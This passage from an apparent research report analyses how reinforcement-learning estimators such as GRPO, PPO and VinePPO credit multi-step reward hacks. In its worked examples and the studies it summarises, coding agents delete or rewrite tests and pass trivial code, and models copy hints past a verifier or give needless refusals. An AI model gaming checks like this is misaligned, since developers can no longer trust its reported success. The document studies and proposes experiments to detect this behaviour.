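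*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reports a related pattern in a trained model. It ranked the samples within each group and compared the probabilities of the correct ones before and after GRPO training. Training usually raised the probability of the likelier correct samples but almost never that of the rarest ones. This counts against the idea that GRPO readily amplifies any lucky success. However, the paper measured the probabilities of exact responses, and a type of behaviour can become more common while one wording of it becomes rarer.

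F-GRPO multiplies a group's advantages by $(1 - k/N)^\gamma$, where $k$ is the number of successes and $N$ is the group size. With $\gamma = 1$, a group of eight with one success keeps 88% of its weight, and one with six successes keeps 25%. On mathematics problems, this scaling raised the share that Qwen2.5-7B solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%. The formula uses only the reward, so it would equally favour a group whose single success was a hack.

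### When only the hack succeeds

If honest attempts never pass, the value is 0.01 after the setup and zero without it. The setup's expected change in log-odds is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.0009$, only a quarter more than before. The noise falls by much more because every reward now comes from a hack, so REINFORCE needs about 1,000 episodes instead of 28,500. VinePPO needs 130 episodes, or about 2,500 runs including the continuations.

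Bay and Yearick call a group silent when all its rewards are equal. If $v$ is the chance of reward, this happens with probability $v^G + (1-v)^G$. They report that 44% of groups of eight are silent in their data. On the hack-only task, 99.2% of groups of eight are silent. Even so, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the setup's average update 2.6 times as large as under RLOO with groups of eight, and 7.8 times as large with groups of 64.

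In *SPPO*, Wang and colleagues give the advantage of a success under GRPO as $\sqrt{(1-v)/v}$. For very large groups, this is 31.6 on the hack-only task and 2.0 on the task with honest solutions. The setup's average update on the hack-only task would then be 0.028, close to its size in the original example. As before, the scaling matters mainly when a run mixes impossible tasks with ordinary ones.

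Bay and Yearick's simulation is consistent with this. Across 6,000 simulated prompts, each with its own adjustable chance of success, GRPO improved the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The simulation has no language model and no sequence of moves, so it doesn't directly test how either method credits a setup. It supports only the claim about how the two methods weight rare rewards.

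### The setup and the exploit rise together

Let $p$ be the probability of the setup and $q$ the probability of the exploit after it. In the task with honest solutions, the average changes in their log-odds per episode, for a learning rate of 1, are

$$\Delta \operatorname{logit} p = 0.8\,pq\,(1-p), \qquad \Delta \operatorname{logit} q = 0.8\,pq\,(1-q).$$

The updates to the setup and the exploit both contain the factor $pq$, the frequency of the full hack. The setup is more valuable when the exploit is more likely to follow, and the agent gets more chances to practise the exploit when the setup is more common. While both are rare, their log-odds rise at almost the same rate.

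The exploit stays rare for a long time, then rises steeply. With a learning rate of 0.01 and enough averaging to suppress noise, it takes about 76,000 episodes to go from 1% to 50%, and it stays below 5% for the first 69,000. By then the setup has risen from 10% to 30%, but the full hack still occurs in only 1.5% of episodes. In the last 7,000 episodes, the full hack climbs to 36%. A developer who counts only completed hacks would see almost nothing during the first 69,000 episodes, even though weakened tests would have become three times as frequent.

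A blind critic with a small λ would hold the setup at 10% but still let the exploit improve. The exploit would take about 135,000 episodes to reach 50%, less than twice as long, and by then the setup's advantage would be back at 0.36.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes similar growth in honest reasoning. It treats the chance of solving a task as the product of the chances of getting each step right, so small gains at several steps can make a task solvable that had seemed out of reach. In its experiments, reinforcement learning unlocked 22.6% of the tasks with no initial successes, and the average success rate on the unlocked tasks rose from 0 to 0.60. The correlation between getting all the steps right and getting the final answer right ranged from 0.69 to 0.96.

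*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) studies when a final reward is enough to teach a sequence of steps. One of its conditions is that the right step has at least a fixed advantage at every stage, as long as the policy is at least as likely to take the right steps as it was at the start. Measured in reward, the setup meets this condition whenever $q$ is above zero, because its margin over leaving the tests alone is $0.8q$. That margin is 0.008 here and can shrink only if the exploit becomes rarer. The condition applies whether or not the rewarded outcome is the intended one.

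### A plan that the agent states early

So far, the deletion has not helped predict what the agent will do next. Reasoning models often write out a plan before they act, and that plan can make the exploit very likely. Suppose that in one episode out of 800, the agent writes a plan to delete the tests and submit trivial code. It then always deletes the tests, and it carries out the exploit 80% of the time. In episodes without a plan, it still deletes the tests 10% of the time but never carries out the exploit. The full hack still occurs in one episode out of 1,000.

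The value after the plan is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.84$, and the plan's advantage is 0.64. Its average update is only 0.0008 because the agent rarely writes the plan. But REINFORCE now needs only about 1,060 episodes to separate that update from noise, because the plan distinguishes deletions that lead to a hack from harmless ones.

An accurate critic or VinePPO would give the credit to the planning tokens and almost none to the deletion, since the deletion is certain by then. A shared advantage gives both +0.80 in a successful hack. A critic may detect a stated plan more easily than a change to a file, because the intention appears in its input text. That would move PPO closer to the accurate row of the table.

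*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) offers indirect evidence that reasoning about an exploit accompanies hacking. A judge model scored chains of thought on coding tasks for whether they identified a way to exploit a gap between the evaluator and the intended task. Direct probes also tested whether models understood the evaluator. Models visibly hacked only when they also showed a measurable signal on these probes. A model can understand an exploit without writing out a plan, so this result doesn't establish that planning tokens receive the credit.

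*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) examined when a hack's success is determined by cutting models' reasoning short at different points and measuring how often the resulting answers passed. On coding tasks with a loophole in the prompt, a model that had learned to hack could pass at the beginning of its reasoning, while one that had not could pass only once its reasoning had reached the solution. Value was therefore high very early in the hacking model's text, but this does not mean that the early tokens had a high advantage. If the model hacks whatever it writes first, the value is already high at the prompt, and early tokens can raise it only slightly.

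### Clipping and rare tokens

When PPO or GRPO makes several updates from one batch, clipping limits the relative change in a token's probability, so it holds back rare tokens more than common ones (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). With the usual limit of 0.2, a token at 0.01 stops receiving positive updates once it passes 0.012 (*DAPO*, 2025). A token at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which no probability can reach. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same limit as a maximum gain proportional to the old probability, so a token at 0.08 can gain at most 0.016. If the coding agent's setup and exploit were each a single token, the setup could rise from 10% to 12% within one batch and the exploit from 1% to 1.2%. The exploit would take 22 batches to reach 50% if it hit its ceiling in every batch.

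The probability of a setup of several uncertain tokens can rise more, because the rule applies to each token separately. Three tokens with a probability of 0.46 each give a setup probability of 0.1. If each token's probability rises by a fifth, the setup probability rises to 0.17.

Once the setup's probability passes its ceiling, successful episodes no longer push it up, but failed ones still push it down. At a ratio of 1.2, the average change in log-odds is about −0.017 per episode, more than twenty times the size of the setup's ordinary update. The setup therefore tends to fall back towards the ceiling until a new batch resets the comparison. The same happens to any rare token, whether it helps or not.

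None of this applies to the first update of each batch if two conditions hold. The reference must be the trainer as it was before the batch, as *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and identical calculations must produce both sets of probabilities, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds. Clipping therefore does not protect against reinforcing a rare setup in a run with one update per batch, such as *DeepSeekMath*'s.

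DAPO made 16 updates from each batch of 8,192 episodes, or one update per 512 episodes. If one episode in a thousand contained the full hack, only about 40% of updates would include one. Early on, the setup and exploit may rarely approach their clipping ceilings, so clipping should slow the steep part of the growth more than the early part. This is an estimate from the example, and other episodes could also change the probabilities of the same tokens through shared parameters.

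Several teams consider the ceiling a defect because rare tokens can begin useful strategies. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that words such as "However" and "Wait", which often start a new line of reasoning, lost their gradient after the first of 16 updates. The paper's method, CISPO, limits the size of the ratio but keeps every token's gradient, and it matched DAPO on a mathematics benchmark in half the training steps. DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28, which would shorten the exploit's minimum path from 22 batches to 16.

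BandPO goes further and limits how far the whole distribution over next tokens may move. With a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.1, its formula would let the exploit's probability rise from 1% to about 13% in one batch. Qi and colleagues also replace the ratio with an estimate of the change in the distribution, arguing that a large relative change in a rare token's probability is only a small absolute one. These changes make it easier for the model to learn rare good moves, but also rare hacks.

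### Predictions that an experiment could refute

An experimenter could fine-tune a model so that the setup and exploit start at known rates, and add a useless action that starts at the same rate as the setup. Training runs would need the same clipping limits, number of episodes and number of updates per batch, or a difference between PPO and REINFORCE might not be due to the critic. The five views make different predictions about how often the setup occurs.

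| View | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Critic-free training is more dangerous | On tasks with no honest solution, GRPO makes the setup common in fewer episodes than token-level PPO with λ = 0.95 | PPO gets there as early or earlier across many seeds |
| Shared advantages separate useful tokens from useless ones | The setup outgrows the useless action, and an exploit ten times rarer needs roughly a hundred times as many episodes | With enough episodes, the useless action still rises as much as the setup |
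| A critic credits preparation more precisely | The critic's prediction rises at the deletion before hacking is common, and a λ well below 1 speeds up the setup | The prediction stays flat until hacking is common, or a lower λ only delays the setup |
| Sampled continuations credit a step most reliably | In equal numbers of episodes, VinePPO raises the setup sooner than GRPO, and more continuations raise it sooner still | Extra continuations make no difference to the setup |
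| The reach of the reward matters most | With full reach and enough episodes, every unbiased estimator reinforces the setup, and with MONA and an indifferent overseer none does | The setup outgrows the useless action under MONA, or one unbiased estimator never reinforces it |

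## Experiments that compare training algorithms under exploitable rewards

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 test parts of these predictions. Four trained models without a critic on rewards that the models could exploit. The fifth included PPO, which uses a critic, but on a task where the reward could not be exploited.

### One rewarded refusal under GRPO, RLOO and DAPO

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared three critic-free algorithms on a deliberately faulty reward. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which read images as well as text, to answer harmless and risky questions about pictures. One exact refusal phrase earned +5 and most other responses earned −1, whatever the question, so a model could maximise its reward by giving that refusal every time. Training consisted of two passes over 500 questions, with eight episodes per question.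 A much larger Qwen model then judged the answers to 500 test questions and counted needless refusals as hacks.

Across models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, GRPO's hacking rate was 48–53% and RLOO's was 67–68%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% to 48.5% to 45.5% as model size increased. With the smallest model, RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest.

Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower rate to its division by the group's standard deviation, which they say dilutes extreme rewards. This is consistent with the argument that the same division amplifies rare successes, because it shrinks advantages when the standard deviation is above 1 and enlarges them when it is below 1. In a group with one refusal at +5 and seven responses at −1, RLOO gives the refusal an advantage of +6 and GRPO gives it +2.65. If the rewards were 1 and 0, RLOO would give +1 and GRPO would still give +2.65.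 With rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation never exceeds 0.5, so GRPO always enlarges the advantages. The protection that Yao and colleagues describe therefore wouldn't carry over to an agent whose tests either pass or fail.

The reward also had parts that the summary of +5 and −1 leaves out. A response with "sorry" or "cannot" but not the exact phrase earned +1, and every five words beyond the first fifteen subtracted 0.5. A helpful answer of 100 words thus scored −9.5, and cutting ten words from it raised the score by 1. Early in training, when the exact phrase was presumably rare, differences in length may have caused much of the variation in reward. The runs would then partly measure how quickly each algorithm learned to write short responses.

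The size of an advantage matters here because the runs included a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Fontana and colleagues showed that AdamW largely cancels a constant factor on the rewards, but only without such a penalty. In a group split between +5 and −1, the standard deviation is between 2 and 3. Dividing by it weakens the reward by that factor but leaves GRPO's penalty at full strength, so the model stays closer to its starting point. The RLOO runs also differed from the GRPO runs by including the penalty in the reward. A GRPO run without the division would have separated the effects of these two differences.

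DAPO's results suggest that dividing by the standard deviation isn't the whole explanation. DAPO also does this, yet with the smallest model it hacked as often as RLOO. Yao and colleagues attribute DAPO's improvement with model size to decoupled clipping, which sets different upper and lower limits, but they list only a single clipping limit of 0.2 for these runs.

The rate of 67–68% may also be a ceiling. The judge did not count a correct refusal of a risky question as a hack, so a model that refused everything would have a hack rate below 100%. If about two thirds of the test questions were harmless, that model's rate would be roughly the one RLOO reached at every size, and any further differences between algorithms would not be visible. Yao and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds.

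In other experiments, with GRPO and a 2-billion-parameter model, the same team started from a reward that favoured refusals and added a check against a reference answer. The hacking rate fell from 42.6% to 25.5%. This drop is about as large as the gap between GRPO and RLOO in the stress test, although the data differed.

The hack in the stress test is a single short response, so the results show how quickly each algorithm reinforces a rewarded response as a whole, but not how it treats an early step that earns no reward.

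### The effect of dividing by the standard deviation

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested the division more cleanly in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome that is partly random. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the actual outcome, which is highest on average when the model reports the true probability. They compared GRPO, GRPO without the division, RLOO and PPO, first with a minimal simulated model and then with Qwen3-4B, which had to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

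| Algorithm | Simulated outcomes | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

GRPO pushed its predictions towards 0 or 1. To see why, suppose the true probability is 0.7 and half the episodes in a group predict 0.7 while the other half predict 0.9. If the outcome is yes, the bolder prediction earns 0.25 more. If it is no, the bolder prediction earns 1.10 less. The average difference is

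$$0.7 \times 0.25 - 0.3 \times 1.10 = -0.15,$$

so training should favour 0.7. Every episode in the group faces the same outcome, and GRPO divides by the spread of rewards under that outcome. The two advantages then differ by exactly 2 in either case, and the average difference becomes $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 2 = +0.8$. GRPO rewards the bolder prediction because the division has removed the information about how costly a mistake is.

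Here the division changed the end result of training as well as its speed, because in this task one random outcome set the rewards of the whole group. When episodes pass or fail independently, the division doesn't change the direction of a single prompt's average update, so this result gives no reason to expect GRPO to favor a setup on such tasks.

The similar results of RLOO and PPO bear more directly on the choice of estimator. Bereket and Leskovec used PPO with $\lambda = 1$, so its critic and RLOO's leave-one-out average should lead to much the same policy, and they did. They did not test a smaller $\lambda$, where a critic's predictions would matter for the credit given to a setup.

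Further runs of the simulation used ten updates per batch, with clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.001. Neither limit noticeably changed the calibration of any method.

### Group size and differences between runs

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 GRPO runs under 33 training recipes. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems. In most runs, the prompt named a function that would test the solution but did not show it, so the model could write its own version. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing either the real tests or the model's own earned 3 more. Deng and colleagues defined hacking onset as the first training step at which at least half the sampled episodes hacked.

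Onset could come earlier with more episodes per prompt. This is consistent with the prediction that larger groups find rare hacks sooner, but it could also be simply because each step included more episodes. Each step used 16 prompts, so going from 16 to 64 episodes per prompt raised the episodes per step from 256 to 1,024. The model would have learned the hack from fewer episodes only if onset came in less than a quarter as many steps.

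GRPO's scaling could also contribute, because it gives a lone success a larger advantage in a larger group. For a very rare hack, increasing the group size from 16 to 64 episodes roughly doubles the average push per episode. Without the scaling, the push would grow by only 5%. Repeating the comparison with Dr. GRPO, at a fixed number of episodes per step, would show how much of the effect comes from the scaling.

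The initial hacking rate did not determine onset, and a policy that hacked more often before training could reach it much later than one that hacked less. The order of the prompts did affect onset. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns from a few recorded runs how hacking spreads between prompts, and used it to choose four new orderings. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these than with four standard orderings. Putting easy problems first tended to make onset earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because hard problems then bunch together late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the hack.

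Onset also varied between runs of the same recipe. When Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five others, the average error was 23.5%, and with 32 episodes per prompt it was 40%. The error was exactly zero for the recipe that lowered the learning rate from $7 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3 \times 10^{-5}$, most likely because none of its runs reached the threshold. Deng and colleagues assign the last training step as the onset of any run that never reaches it.

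These figures are a baseline for judging any comparison of estimators. The order of the prompts could cause a twofold difference in onset between PPO and GRPO, and the seeds could cause a smaller one. The learning rate is a particular problem because the same value can produce different step sizes under different estimators.

### Failed tampering that returns

In the runs by Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tampering with tests became less common before it took over. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The models could rewrite the test function, and the reward had the same amounts as in SimHack. Both models went through three phases, in all five seeds:

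- In roughly the first 10 steps, many episodes rewrote the tests, but most of the new tests contained checks that the model's own code failed.
- From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly left the tests alone and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After that, rewriting returned in a form that always passed, with print statements in place of the checks.

After 200 steps, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the held-out problems and Llama-3.2-3B hacked 78.9%. Without access to the tests, they solved 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems. Versions of the same models trained without access solved 15.2% and 6.8%.

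A small extension of the coding example reproduces this pattern. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent rewrites the tests, $q$ the probability that a rewrite is trivial to pass, and $s$ the success rate of honest attempts with the tests intact. Assume that a non-trivial rewrite always leads to failure. The expected reward is then $q$ after a rewrite and $s$ without one, and for a learning rate of 1 the average changes are

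$$\Delta \operatorname{logit} p = p(1-p)(q-s), \qquad \Delta \operatorname{logit} q = p\,q\,(1-q).$$

Rewriting becomes less common while $q$ is below $s$, but $q$ keeps rising because only trivial rewrites earn the reward. Once $q$ passes $s$, rewriting becomes more common again. Suppose the model at first rewrites the tests in half the episodes, 2% of the rewrites are trivial, and honest attempts succeed 10% of the time. Rewriting then falls to 15% of episodes before it recovers. If honest attempts succeed 5% of the time instead, it falls only to 42%.

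Wu and Tang found a similar dependence on honest reward. They capped the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update, with caps from 50 down to 10 out of 256 episodes. With lower caps, the middle phase was shorter and successful rewriting returned sooner. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding honest solutions and never returned to rewriting, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, did return. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts in the middle phase also taught the models what a passing output looks like. The two formulas produce the rebound without any such learning, so the rebound alone is weak evidence that the learning occurred.

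In the original coding example, weakening the tests never hurts an honest attempt, so weakening them receives positive credit on average from the start. Here, an early move receives negative credit at first, because the agent usually follows it with poor moves, but it eventually dominates. A developer who saw tampering decline over the first 25 steps could wrongly conclude that training was removing it.

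The formulas describe average updates, so they apply equally to RLOO and to PPO with an accurate critic. The experiment tested only GRPO. The model wrote the code and the tests in one response, with no reply from the environment between them, so the hack was single-step by Farquhar and colleagues' definition.

### When correct answers and hacks earn the same reward

Hacking can spread even when it earns no more than correct work. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse an automatic check that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. Let $p_G$ and $p_H$ be the probabilities of correct responses and hacks, and let $h$ be the hacks' share of all accepted responses. Under exact gradient ascent on the check's reward, the ratio $p_H/p_G$ rises if and only if

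$$(g_H - g_G)\cdot(g_G - g_N) + h\,\lVert g_H - g_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

Here $g_G$, $g_H$ and $g_N$ are the directions that make correct, hacked and rejected responses more likely. The first term can have either sign, and it is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. The second term is never negative, and it grows with the hacks' share because hacks then contribute more of the gradient.

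In the simplest case, each of the three kinds of response has its own adjustable number. The logarithm of $p_H/p_G$ then changes in proportion to

$$(p_H - p_G)(1 - p_H - p_G),$$

so whichever rewarded behaviour is already more common pulls further ahead. In a real model the first term can reverse this. That may help explain why the initial hacking rate was a poor guide in the *SimHack* runs.

To test the theory, Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a table. The check covered only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last pair and errors before it, so copying the hint was a hack that passed the check. Before GRPO, 30.5% of responses were correct and 39.1% were hacks. After 20 rounds of 16 episodes each, averaged over five seeds, 2.2% were correct and 97.2% were hacks. The check accepted 99.4% of responses, so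 the reward rose while the model got worse at the task. A second starting mixture gave the same result.

The condition describes the exact gradient, so it applies on average to any unbiased estimator, including RLOO, PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and VinePPO. Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from the training record which accepted responses are wrong, because the check would have returned the same rewards if all of them had been right. A critic trained on those rewards has the same limitation, as do sampled continuations scored by the same check. More precise credit would therefore not identify which of two rewarded behaviours the developers wanted.

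Extra information did help. In further runs, Moya and colleagues revealed the true correctness of a random quarter of the accepted responses, about 72 per run, and used these labels to push the policy away from hacks. Correctness reached 95.2%. Every hack in this experiment was again a single response, with no preparatory move.

### A direct comparison with a separate setup

None of the five studies compares training with a critic to training with a shared advantage on a hack whose early move earns nothing by itself. An experiment could make this comparison using the coding example almost unchanged. In the first turn, the agent works on the repository and may delete the difficult tests. The environment confirms the changes, and in the second turn the agent submits its code. The remaining tests determine the reward, and the original tests only measure honest success.

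The experimenters would first fine-tune one model until it deletes the tests in 10% of episodes and submits trivial code in 10% of the episodes with weak tests. It should also give a file an odd name in 10% of episodes, independently of the deletion. They would choose problems that the model solves honestly about 20% of the time. Seven training schemes would separate the main causes:

| Scheme | Reason to include it |
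|---|---|
| RLOO | A shared advantage without scaling |
| GRPO | The effect of dividing by the standard deviation |
| PPO, $\lambda = 1$ | A critic that serves only as a baseline |
| PPO, $\lambda = 0.95$, untrained critic | A critic that must discover the hack during training |
| PPO, $\lambda = 0.95$, critic pretrained on the starting model's episodes | A critic that may already predict the hack |
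| VinePPO, nine continuations per boundary | Measured values, with the files restored as well as the text |
| MONA with an indifferent overseer | The amount by which shared parameters alone change the setup |

All the runs would share the order of prompts, the drift penalty, the clipping limits and the number of updates per batch. The experimenters would tune each scheme's learning rate on a version with protected tests until honest success improved equally fast under every scheme. They would then compare the schemes at equal numbers of training episodes and at equal computing time, including the time spent on the critic and the continuations. Because results varied between seeds in *SimHack*, each scheme needs at least ten runs.

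The main measurement is the probability of the setup. Sampling 1,000 first turns at regular intervals would estimate a rate of 10% with a standard error of about one percentage point, without finishing any episodes. The experimenters should measure the exploit separately by starting the agent in a repository with weak tests, because ordinary episodes rarely reach that state. They should also log the critic's prediction just before and after each deletion, and the credit that the deletion's tokens receive.

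The starting rates allow the schemes to differ. The setup's average update, by the same calculation as before, equals its standard error after about 350 episodes with a shared advantage, 77 with VinePPO and 7 with a perfectly accurate critic. VinePPO's 77 episodes would take about 1,460 runs of the agent, including continuations. The useful result is how many episodes it takes for the deletion rate to double to 20%, compared with what happens to the odd file name.

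The five views' earlier predictions also apply here, and this design makes three of them more specific. If critic-free training is more dangerous, the rate of the setup doubles well before it does under PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$ and an untrained critic when the model is trained with RLOO or GRPO. If a critic credits preparation more precisely, the rate doubles first under PPO with the pretrained critic, and that critic's prediction rises by about 0.07 at the deletion. If sampled continuations are the most reliable, the rate doubles in fewer episodes under VinePPO than under RLOO, though it may take more computing time.

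If both PPO runs start with an untrained critic, including the one with $\lambda = 1$, they differ only in whether the critic's later predictions affect the credit. A difference in the setup's growth between the two runs would then be direct evidence about the critic's role, which a comparison between PPO and GRPO can't provide on its own.

The compute required is within reach of a university group. The totals that Deng and colleagues report work out to about 13 GPU-hours per GRPO run with the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 49 with the 4-billion-parameter one. Seventy runs would take roughly 930 GPU-hours with the smaller model or 3,400 with the larger, not counting the additional compute for critics, continuations and a second turn.
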